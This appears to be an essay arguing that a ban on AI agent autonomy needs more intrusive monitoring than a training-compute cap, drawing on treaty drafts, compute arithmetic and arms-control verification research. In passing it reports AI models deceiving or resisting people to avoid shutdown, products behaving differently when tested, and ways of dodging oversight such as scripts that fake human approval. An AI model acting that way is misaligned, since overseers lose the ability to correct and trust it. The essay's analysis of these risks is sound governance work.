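# Why banning AI autonomy demands more intrusive monitoring than capping training compute

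## What an agent ban and a training-compute cap would each forbid

A compute cap and an agent ban are two proposed ways for governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI). A compute cap would forbid developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. An agent ban would forbid AI systems that act on their own beyond some level. Both respond to the worry that AI could cause very large-scale harm or escape human control, but the cap applies while a company is building a model, and the ban applies mostly while somebody is using one. The claim at issue is that this difference makes an agent ban much harder to police without looking into people's private affairs.

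### Training a model and running it

General-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. After that, anyone who has the weights can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. In the report's example, a person asks for help with a trip, and the model produces an itinerary based on what it has learned about geography,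 transport and food.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with fractions. This total is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The largest training run publicly known by July 2026, for the model Grok 4, took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A single A100 would need about 50,000 years to perform that many operations.

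Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates these by dividing a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the Nvidia H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Running at their rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would match the Grok 4 total in about 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain that speed.

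Developing a model further after pre-training usually takes much less compute than pre-training itself. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Running a finished model also takes little hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

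### From a model to an agent

A model alone produces an output and stops. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act in pursuit of a goal, for example by running code or sending messages. Most of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can act repeatedly.

In the trip example, a user writes that she wants to be in Lisbon by Friday evening for under 300 euros. The scaffold sends this goal to the model with a list of tools, such as a web browser, her calendar and a payment service. The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as searching for Friday morning flights. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to its record of the task and sends the whole record back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task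 as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money. Depending on its permissions, the software either shows her a flight and waits for a click or pays for the flight itself. The model's weights and training compute are the same in both cases.

The two settings differ in autonomy, the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes choosing the goal, which stays with the user, from choosing the means,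 which passes to the agent, as when our traveller chose Lisbon and the software chose the airline.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that it is a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and finds this fallacy in the EU AI Act and in American and Singaporean guidance. It holds that a chatbot with elaborate instructions differs in architecture from a system that calls other software by itself, and that a single scale hides the difference. Legislators might like this view because banning an architecture is simpler than banning everything above a certain level of autonomy, but such a ban would be broad. The architecture amounts to a loop and some connections to other programs, so the ban would cover assistants that ask before each purchase as well as those that don't. The main proposals for limiting autonomy do not go that far.

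### The two rules

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP, which varies from draft to draft. In the version Barnett describes, states also move all chip clusters over a certain size into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective. People may keep running existing models. Such a cap is stricter than the compute threshold already in European law. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties, but may still build it.

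An agent ban forbids AI systems above some level of autonomy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) is the closest thing to a published blueprint. It proposes hard ceilings on "agency" and cites treaty proposals for compute caps as its model. Nobody could continue to develop or deploy a system above the ceiling. Boddy and Joseph would measure how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. They would measure all three with probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. They acknowledge that the proposal still needs to be tested on real agents. Autonomy also has no unit yet, whereas compute is counted in FLOP. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for counting FLOP, but they consider the details uncritical when the compute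 in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year.

A ban would also be hard to word. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of an agent, even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. A nightly script that has a model read incoming invoices and then pays them fits OpenAI's description but arguably not Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed every step in advance. Legislators would have to decide whether to ban such a script.

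It would also have to say whom it binds. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it to a purpose, and a user puts it to work. An agent ban could take hold at several points along such a chain, and three forms are worth keeping apart:

- A ban on developers would forbid companies to build or sell agents above the permitted level. It binds the fewest parties, and an authority could enforce much of it by testing products before sale. A customer who buys access to an ordinary model can still write a scaffold for it.
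- A ban on providers would forbid companies that run models for customers to serve such agents, whoever wrote the scaffold. If the scaffold sits on the customer's computer, the provider sees only the requests that arrive at its servers, and has to work out from them whether a person or a loop is sending them.
- A ban on anyone who runs an agent would bind every user. That includes people who practise local inference, which means running a model on their own hardware with no outside provider. It closes the gaps in the narrower bans at the price of bringing private machines within the law's reach.

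Reed and colleagues, who write about regulated industries and do not propose a ban, find that no single actor in the chain has complete information. The developers who know a model's weaknesses don't know how it is used, and its users don't know those weaknesses. The finding also applies to autonomy, which comes from a model, a scaffold and a set of permissions, each of which a different party may control.

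### Why some researchers want to limit autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risk to them. The researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, collected statements about the benefits and harms of agents and sorted them under fourteen values, including accuracy and truthfulness. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security rose with autonomy, though benefits for some other values, such as efficiency, could rise too. They object to systems at the far end of the scale, which write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, because they find no clear benefit in them. They think semi-autonomous systems strike a better balance between risks and benefits. As a precedent, they cite a false alarm in 1980 when, by their account,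 computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people caught the error by comparing separate warning systems. They argue from reasoning and precedent, and do not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns of loss of control. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once switched off, and a capable enough agent might deceive or resist people to stay on. Nobody yet knows how to specify goals that reliably exclude this. The likelihood of such an outcome is also unknown, so the paper argues from precaution. It divides agency into the range of actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence, and holds that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

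Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how probable an answer is and pursue no goals. This is a research plan, not a draft law, but they acknowledge a problem that any law would have to address. Someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having outside software carry out the answers. They therefore want legislation and treaties as well as technical safeguards, since a developer who builds a model with no goals of its own may still have no control over the software that others connect to it.

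### A yardstick for intrusiveness

Intrusiveness means how far monitoring reaches into private content and conduct, and how many people it reaches. The depth depends on what an inspector must see for a rule to work. In rising order:

1. Chips and power: how many chips of what type a building contains, and how much electricity it draws.
2. The type of workload: whether the chips are training a model or running one. Workload classification tries to tell this from measurements, ideally without access to the data.
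3. Account identity and volume: who a provider's customers are and how heavily they use its models. Know-your-customer rules, which oblige a provider to establish who it is serving, produce information of this kind.
4. The content of code, prompts and transcripts: what a customer asked for, what the model answered and which actions followed.
5. Private devices and downstream conduct: what runs on computers in homes and offices, and what people and programs do with the results.

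This scale is a tool for comparing the two rules. No treaty or statute sets it out, though parts of it follow the technical literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has inspectors first confirm the number and type of chips, which can exempt a site from further checks, and only then check what the remaining chips are doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measurements from outside a data centre, analysis of the code running on the chips, and limits on consumer hardware with possible monitoring of some of it. The ranking by privacy is a judgement, and some placements are debatable because a customer's name sometimes reveals more than a page of their code.

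Monitoring varies in how many people it covers as well as how deeply it intrudes. An inspector who reads every line of code at three laboratories examines the work of a few thousand employees in detail. Requiring every chatbot user to prove their identity intrudes less on each person but could affect a large part of the public, since almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared.

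### The claim and the objections to it

On this scale, the claim is that a compute cap can work mainly with the first two kinds of information, at a limited number of large sites, while an agent ban would lead inspectors to examine transcripts and private devices, and to monitor everyone who uses a capable model. The claim rests partly on Heim and Koessler's observation that cloud companies can verify how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. It also rests on the Lisbon trip example, in which changing one permission could make a lawful assistant illegal without any new chips or training. The claim looks strongest for a ban on everyone who runs an agent and weakest for a ban on developers, who are few and whose products an authority can test.

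Compute caps can also become intrusive. As researchers find more efficient training methods, a dangerous model takes less compute, so the cap has to come down and monitoring has to cover smaller groups of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that finding hidden computing capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls. A comparison that looks only at a cap's first year would therefore understate the monitoring it requires later.

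The two rules may not be substitutes. A cap lets existing models work as agents, while an agent ban lets a developer train a far larger model, provided that it only answers questions. If the harm comes from agents built on existing models, the cap's lighter inspections are not a reason to choose it.

The remaining objection is that limits on autonomy may not need close surveillance. Most laws work without an inspector watching everyone they bind. Product tests before sale, identity checks at providers, or investigation and liability after harm might keep most agents within bounds without anyone reading the transcripts of people who have done nothing wrong. How much evasion a government could tolerate under these rules depends on the harm it fears, because a penalty after the fact is little use against a catastrophe.

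## Why counting chips is easier than checking for autonomy

The theoretical case for the claim consists of five premises:

1. A large training run needs many specialised chips, which are scarce.
2. An authority can find and count scarce chips.
3. Once a capable model exists, running it as an agent takes very little scarce hardware.
4. The same model on the same chip can do both what an agent ban permits and what it forbids.
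5. Only the content of the work, or what people and programs do with it, therefore separates a lawful use from an unlawful one.

If all five premises are true, an agent ban needs closer monitoring than a compute cap. *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, a forum post from late 2024, gives the intuition that a regulator can measure how many chips a company runs without meddling much in its business, whereas rules about which algorithms run on those chips are harder to enforce. But some of the premises are more certain than others, and the conclusion does not follow for every kind of agent ban.

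### How many chips a large run takes

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

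Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. That is about a fifth of its rated 8-bit speed, which allows for more precise arithmetic and for the time chips spend waiting for data. The time needed for a run at the upper threshold is then:

- with 1,000 chips, 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days;
- with 16 chips, 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years.

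A developer who stays within the 16-chip limit would therefore need five years to break the cap. The limit protects the lower threshold much less well, since 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Both times assume that the chips run continuously and that the developer does not combine several small groups of chips over the internet.

So the first premise holds, but a thousand chips is a small enough number to be hard to detect from outside. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outside detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An authority could not rely on satellites to find a month-long run at the compute threshold, so it would need to know where the chips went after they left the factory.

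For new chips this looks feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory for these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Chips already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. According to the paper, further tracing will probably leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A thousandth of those would be enough for the month-long run.

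Inspectors also have to verify what the chips are doing, not only where they are, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that policy proposals favour compute because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, unlike a model's capabilities or its training data. It also finds that the main policy instruments assume, without demonstrating, that the necessary controls are technically feasible. The second premise is therefore well supported for new chips and large sites, but much less so for a few racks of chips bought years ago.

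### How little an agent takes

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, generating one token takes two FLOP for every active parameter, meaning every weight that the model uses for that token. A model with 30 billion active parameters then needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. If an agent built on it produces 50 tokens a second all day, it uses

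6 × 10¹⁰ × 50 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The training run at the treaty's upper threshold is nearly four million times larger. The agent needs 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s while it works, less than 1% of what a single H100 delivers under the assumption above.

The calculation leaves out the compute an agent uses to read the record of its task, which the scaffold keeps sending it. If the agent reads ten tokens for each one it writes, and every token takes the same compute, the ratio falls to about 350,000. Very long records add more compute, but an agent still uses far less than a training run.

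Running a model depends more on memory than on arithmetic speed. Barnett estimates that the leading downloadable models are around one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen H100s could therefore hold such a model, which is within the draft treaty's 16-chip allowance. Smaller models fit on one chip. The limit that makes a forbidden training run take five years would still let the chips' owner run some of the best downloadable models as agents immediately.

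The third premise is weaker for large fleets. Running a million such agents at once would take at least 7,500 H100s. A government that feared only mass deployments could go back to looking for big data centres, although it still wouldn't know whether the chips inside were serving agents or people chatting. The premise also assumes that the user can get hold of a capable model. If the model exists only on its developer's servers, the user has to go through the developer, and an authority can place duties on the developer.

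### What the chip's activity reveals

Training and inference differ physically. During training, the chips must compute updates to the weights and exchange them, which measurements of power or network traffic may detect. Running an agent need not differ physically from running a chatbot, because the chips do the same multiplications whether the text goes to a reader or to a scaffold that uses it to buy a plane ticket.

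Timing and volume can still give grounds for suspicion without anyone reading the requests, so the fifth premise is a little too strong. If an account sends a request every few seconds for three days and nights, probably no person is typing. But these patterns cannot settle whether a use was lawful. The account may belong to a library that is having its archive translated, which hardly anyone would want to ban, and a program can be set to pause between requests so that it looks human.

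Special hardware might make a compute cap even less intrusive, but it would help much less with an agent ban. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor, fitted to AI chips, that would block any operation that takes a training run over a set limit. It could also enforce rules about training data, or stop further training until the developer has carried out a required test. Nobody outside would need to see the data. But the processor can only enforce rules about things it can check on the chip. The permission to pay for the Lisbon flight without asking was a setting in the scaffold, which can run on an ordinary computer elsewhere.

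The late-2024 forum post describes a hypothetical component in every graphics chip that shuts down any AI that is too intelligent. To protect privacy, the component receives only broad diagnostics, and programmers can try to fool it as often as they like. Such a device would be almost impossible to build, according to the post. A component that had to detect autonomy instead of intelligence would face the same difficulties, and it would also have no unit for measuring autonomy.

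The lack of a unit for measuring autonomy is also a legal problem. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post from September 2025, cites the thresholds in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The post calls for equally precise limits on dangerous AI capabilities, such as autonomous replication. It warns that without them, policymakers will fall back on compute caps as the most measurable substitute. Counting chips may therefore appeal partly because it is easy, regardless of how closely it is connected to the harm.

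### What makes an arms agreement verifiable

Coe and Vaynman (2019) study a similar problem between states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, and two states could both gain by agreeing not to run one, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that states are deterred by what inspectors would see besides compliance. They don't accept the usual explanation, fear of cheating, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. An agreement has to give inspectors enough access to detect cheating without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access does both.

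In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Where the watching state relies on its own intelligence, an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. One period of secret weapons work costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success brings a gain of G over being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what a state stands to lose by cheating. S is the value the agreement saves both states, which is therefore the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the probability of detecting work that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the next period.

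Under this condition, the faster one side can break the rule, the larger the share of attempts the other side must detect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, ignoring the discount. If each period's work has a 10% chance of success, the agreement holds as long as the other side detects at least a third of attempts. If the chance doubles to 20%, it has to detect at least seven-eighths.

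Coe and Vaynman's model would understate how hard it would be to ban AI agents, because they assume that little arming gets done in any one period and that everyone knows at once when it has succeeded. Those assumptions suit battleships, but changing an agent's permissions takes seconds, and nobody else needs to find out.

Giving inspectors more access raises τ, but it also reveals things that would help the other side in a war. An agreement therefore also requires that the least access that deters cheating be no more than the inspected state can safely give. Coe and Vaynman expect small, quickly made weapons that resemble civilian goods to need the most access. In their nuclear example, a ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into bombs could require searches of many military bases, because the work is small,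 quick and easy to disguise as testing of conventional explosives. Training and running a model differ in much the same way.

They test the theory on three periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, since spies could easily detect a battleship during the years it took to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it was armed. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their intermediate-range missiles, partly because a sensor could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

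Iraq is the case most relevant to private users. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces could have helped his enemies overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. People with no unlawful agent on their laptops may also have reasons unrelated to AI for refusing a search.

Archives can show that officials worried about this trade-off, but it is harder to prove that the worry decided the outcome. Uncertainty from domestic political change can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The theory also needs adapting before it fits a national law, because citizens can't opt out of a statute the way states can decline to sign a treaty. When the trade-off is severe, a country is more likely to end up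 with searches that people resent or a ban that nobody enforces.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They rate each one on how easily observers can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, which determines how much inspectors need to see. They also rate how widely armed forces and the economy use it (its integration), which determines how much else inspectors would learn. They rate 24 technologies, some of which changed character over time, for a total of 29 cases.

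| Can observers tell the uses apart? | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | Agreements, as on long-range missiles in the 1970s |
| Yes | High | 16 | Many agreements with limited inspections or none, as on warships |
| No | Low | 6 | Some agreements, with close inspection in the case of nuclear material |
| No | High | 5 | Almost no agreements, as on cyber weapons and recent drones |

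Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on once the missiles could be told apart from space rockets by sight. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze. Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached an agreement.

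Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the last row of the table, which they call the dead zone, because any sign of a system's military purpose would be hidden in its code, which states would not let rivals read. This is a forecast based on 24 technologies, all of them weapons or weapon platforms. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is much of what AI does. They also rated the cases themselves, although they used a published codebook.

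Their two questions are still useful for comparing a cap with a ban if we replace civilian and military uses with lawful and unlawful ones. A building with 10,000 AI chips is like a battleship in that it is large and takes time to build, but an unlawful training run may use the same machines as lawful work. The building also holds many commercial secrets, though inspectors could work with restricted access. An agent on a rented server or a home computer is closer to a drone or malicious software. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession, and they accept that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

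### Weapons that differ only in their software

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have worked on this problem for more than a decade. Many armed drones can already navigate themselves while a person decides when to fire. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked how a treaty could forbid machines to make that decision but still allow remote control. They wrote that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be simple to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for a crew. The narrower ban is much harder to verify, since conversion to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann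 (2024) adds that even after a clean inspection, an army could quickly upload a different version.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed to check each attack afterwards:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software turns this record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a single bit of the record. A "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time.
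3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the fighting. The state keeps the full record.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the code.

The scheme doesn't show that a weapon can't act alone. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concedes that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, and argues for verifying human control of each use of force instead. Altmann proposes that the organisation select attacks both at random and on suspicion, and request the records months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting. Reactions too fast for a person, or more groups of drones than a force has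 operators, could raise suspicion. In 2024 he acknowledged that the method still needed development and testing, and that researchers had not yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes checks that rely less on the suspected state's cooperation. Investigators could measure reaction times on the battlefield and examine downed drones. A drone that cannot receive remote commands was probably operating autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip probably was not. But drones may self-destruct or encrypt their data, and a large formation may be following routes programmed in advance. Kallenborn expects such checks to discourage the worst violations, but not all use of autonomous weapons.

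There is now less time to put any of this in place. Altmann hoped for a ban before armies deployed weapons that search an area for targets on their own. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that hardware now in the field meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims guns at them.

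The precedent supports the fifth premise, since advocates of the ban gave up on inspecting the weapon and turned to checking what it does. It also offers a less intrusive way to check conduct. If hashes can show whether an army has altered its records, they could do the same for a company that uses agents. The company would keep its transcripts, and an authority would ask for them only after something had gone wrong.

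The method would work poorly for the general public. Armies already routinely record their remote attacks, and the treaty would have them register every remotely operated weapon. An AI agent may take thousands of small actions a day, and someone who wants to break the law will not install a glass box. A recorded click is also poor evidence of human control, because a short script on a home computer can press "approve". Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, even for a soldier at a console with a camera on the controls.

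### Which agent bans the argument fits

Banning AI autonomy requires more intrusive monitoring than capping training compute if the ban covers everyone who runs an agent, because someone can break it using a few ordinary chips and leave no physical trace. To find most violations, an authority would have to inspect what people's programs do. Lighter monitoring would find few violations, so the ban would offer less protection.

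Most of the argument does not apply to a ban on commercial developers, because an inspector does not need to look at the chips. The authority can buy an agent, give it a task and check whether it asks for approval before it pays. This still means inspecting behavior, but the test takes place in a laboratory and involves no customer data. Gubrud and Altmann make a related point about weapons, arguing that militarily powerful autonomous systems would need extensive development and testing, and that a state would struggle to hide work on that scale.

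Developers might build a product that behaves differently when tested, or keep their most autonomous systems for internal use. Inspectors would then need access to the developers' code and records. That access would be intrusive, but it would affect only a few firms and their staff.

A ban that applies to developers does not cover scaffolds that customers write themselves. A ban that applies to providers would cover the scaffolds that rely on a hosted model, and how intrusive it is depends on whether account data is enough or someone has to read the content.

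### Comparing rules that prevent the same harm

A cap on training compute seems to need less intrusive monitoring than a ban on AI autonomy partly because the cap prevents less harm. A fair comparison would look at how much monitoring each rule needs to prevent the same harm.

If the harm comes from agents built on existing models, such as agents that run frauds, a cap on training compute would not prevent it. To prevent as much of this harm as even a moderately effective agent ban, the authority would have to extend its controls from training to inference and monitor every group of chips that can run a capable model. Some of those groups would be a single chip, so counting them would no longer be easy. Even a complete count would not show which owners were running agents, so inspectors would again have to examine content and conduct.

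The comparison changes if the harm would come from a much more capable model that nobody has trained yet. A cap can stop such a model from being trained, while an agent ban depends on every later user to leave the model's autonomy switched off. Barnett argues that ensuring every user does so is by far the harder task. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy it, developers make many copies during training, and there is no known way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor its use, perhaps down to small clusters of chips.

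A compute cap that works for more than a few years needs more than chip counts. Better algorithms could undermine the cap, so Scher and colleagues' treaty also bans some kinds of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a ban, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some may prove undesirable. Barnett mentions regular interviews with researchers about their work. These measures intrude on content and conduct as much as anything an agent ban would require, but they would apply to far fewer people, because fairly few researchers can yet advance the most capable models.

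## What draft agreements say inspectors would need to see

Anyone who drafts a full rule must specify where inspectors may go and what they may open. Several groups have done this for compute caps, and lawmakers in Brussels and Washington have written rules that cover agents. These texts are weaker evidence than a record of enforcement would be. Nobody has yet enforced any of the compute caps, and their designers have a reason to present the inspections as tolerable because they want governments to adopt the caps. Scher and colleagues cite a historical precedent for nearly every article of their draft treaty, but they concede that a precedent shows only that states can carry out a measure, not that it will work for AI.

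### What the draft treaty would open to inspectors

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The scope of the inspections would depend on the treaty's 16-chip limit and its two compute thresholds, a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring from 10²² FLOP.

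Much of what inspectors would see is hardware. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every group of chips above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared facility. It would also submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead.

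Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. The treaty lists people on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and on-chip devices, some of which could switch the chips off remotely. Operators would declare their workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off. Scher and colleagues think inspectors need continuous physical access at first, because owners could probably get around any remote monitoring that exists today. They expect better mechanisms to take two to five years to develop.

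All of this stays on the two lowest steps of the intrusiveness scale, which cover chips and types of workload. But the treaty also has rules for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and these go much further:

1. Before starting, the developer reports the run and gives the technical body access to all the training code and all the training data.
2. Inspectors representing the United States and China come to the site and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
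3. Both must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and can order a pause.

Training data may contain medical records, bank data or trade secrets. The treaty therefore has the developer supervise and log inspectors' access, and forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices. Inspectors would still be examining content, and the rules would affect smaller developers as well as the largest companies. A start-up or university group could train a model using 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach within weeks, and would need permission from two governments to do so.

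The treaty would affect owners of a few chips much less. Scher and colleagues considered requiring people to register every such chip but decided against it. States would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and to notice when someone assembles a larger group. The drafters chose a threshold of 16 partly because very few individuals own that many H100s, and partly because they think groups of under 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. The treaty would allow challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites if the United States and China both approved. The host state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site.

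### Why the treaty does not police inference

The treaty does not limit how autonomously existing models may work. Scher and colleagues say that their framework concentrates on training, and that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They do not describe these measures, but their commentary on the treaty contains several reasons for this view.

With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore have an operator link its chips with slow cables, which would let them serve existing models but not train large new ones, and nobody would have to look at the data. Slow cables could not block agents while allowing chatbots, because both run on inference. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing something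 dangerous.

They also note that many AI companies already monitor inference, for example to catch users trying to make biological weapons. They don't know how comprehensive this monitoring is, or whether it would remain reliable as models become more capable. They think verifying that chips are used only for permitted purposes will get harder and more expensive as capabilities advance, and might become impossible.

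A third reason concerns models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think a treaty could stop people from using these models. Their draft agreement would instead forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, because a run of that size still needs hardware that inspectors can find. A ban on running agents would have to stop people from running them on models they have already downloaded, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible.

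These remarks only partly support the claim that an agent ban needs closer monitoring. Scher and colleagues were considering dangerous inference in general, such as using AI to research superintelligence, and did not compare their treaty with a ban on autonomy. Their judgement also suits their own argument that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

The treaty's lighter approach to users also depends on capping training early enough. The drafters left inference alone because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then. If one could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI development, the drafters say governments would have to control inference as well as training.

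### A speed limit on running AI

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap on inference that would not require anyone to read what a model is doing. It would limit the total computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of any AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at first through quarterly estimates and later through cryptographically certified figures attached to each output.

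The limit on total computation is a thousand times higher than the level at which the ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty begins. It is also about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, so it would have allowed every training run publicly known by July 2026.

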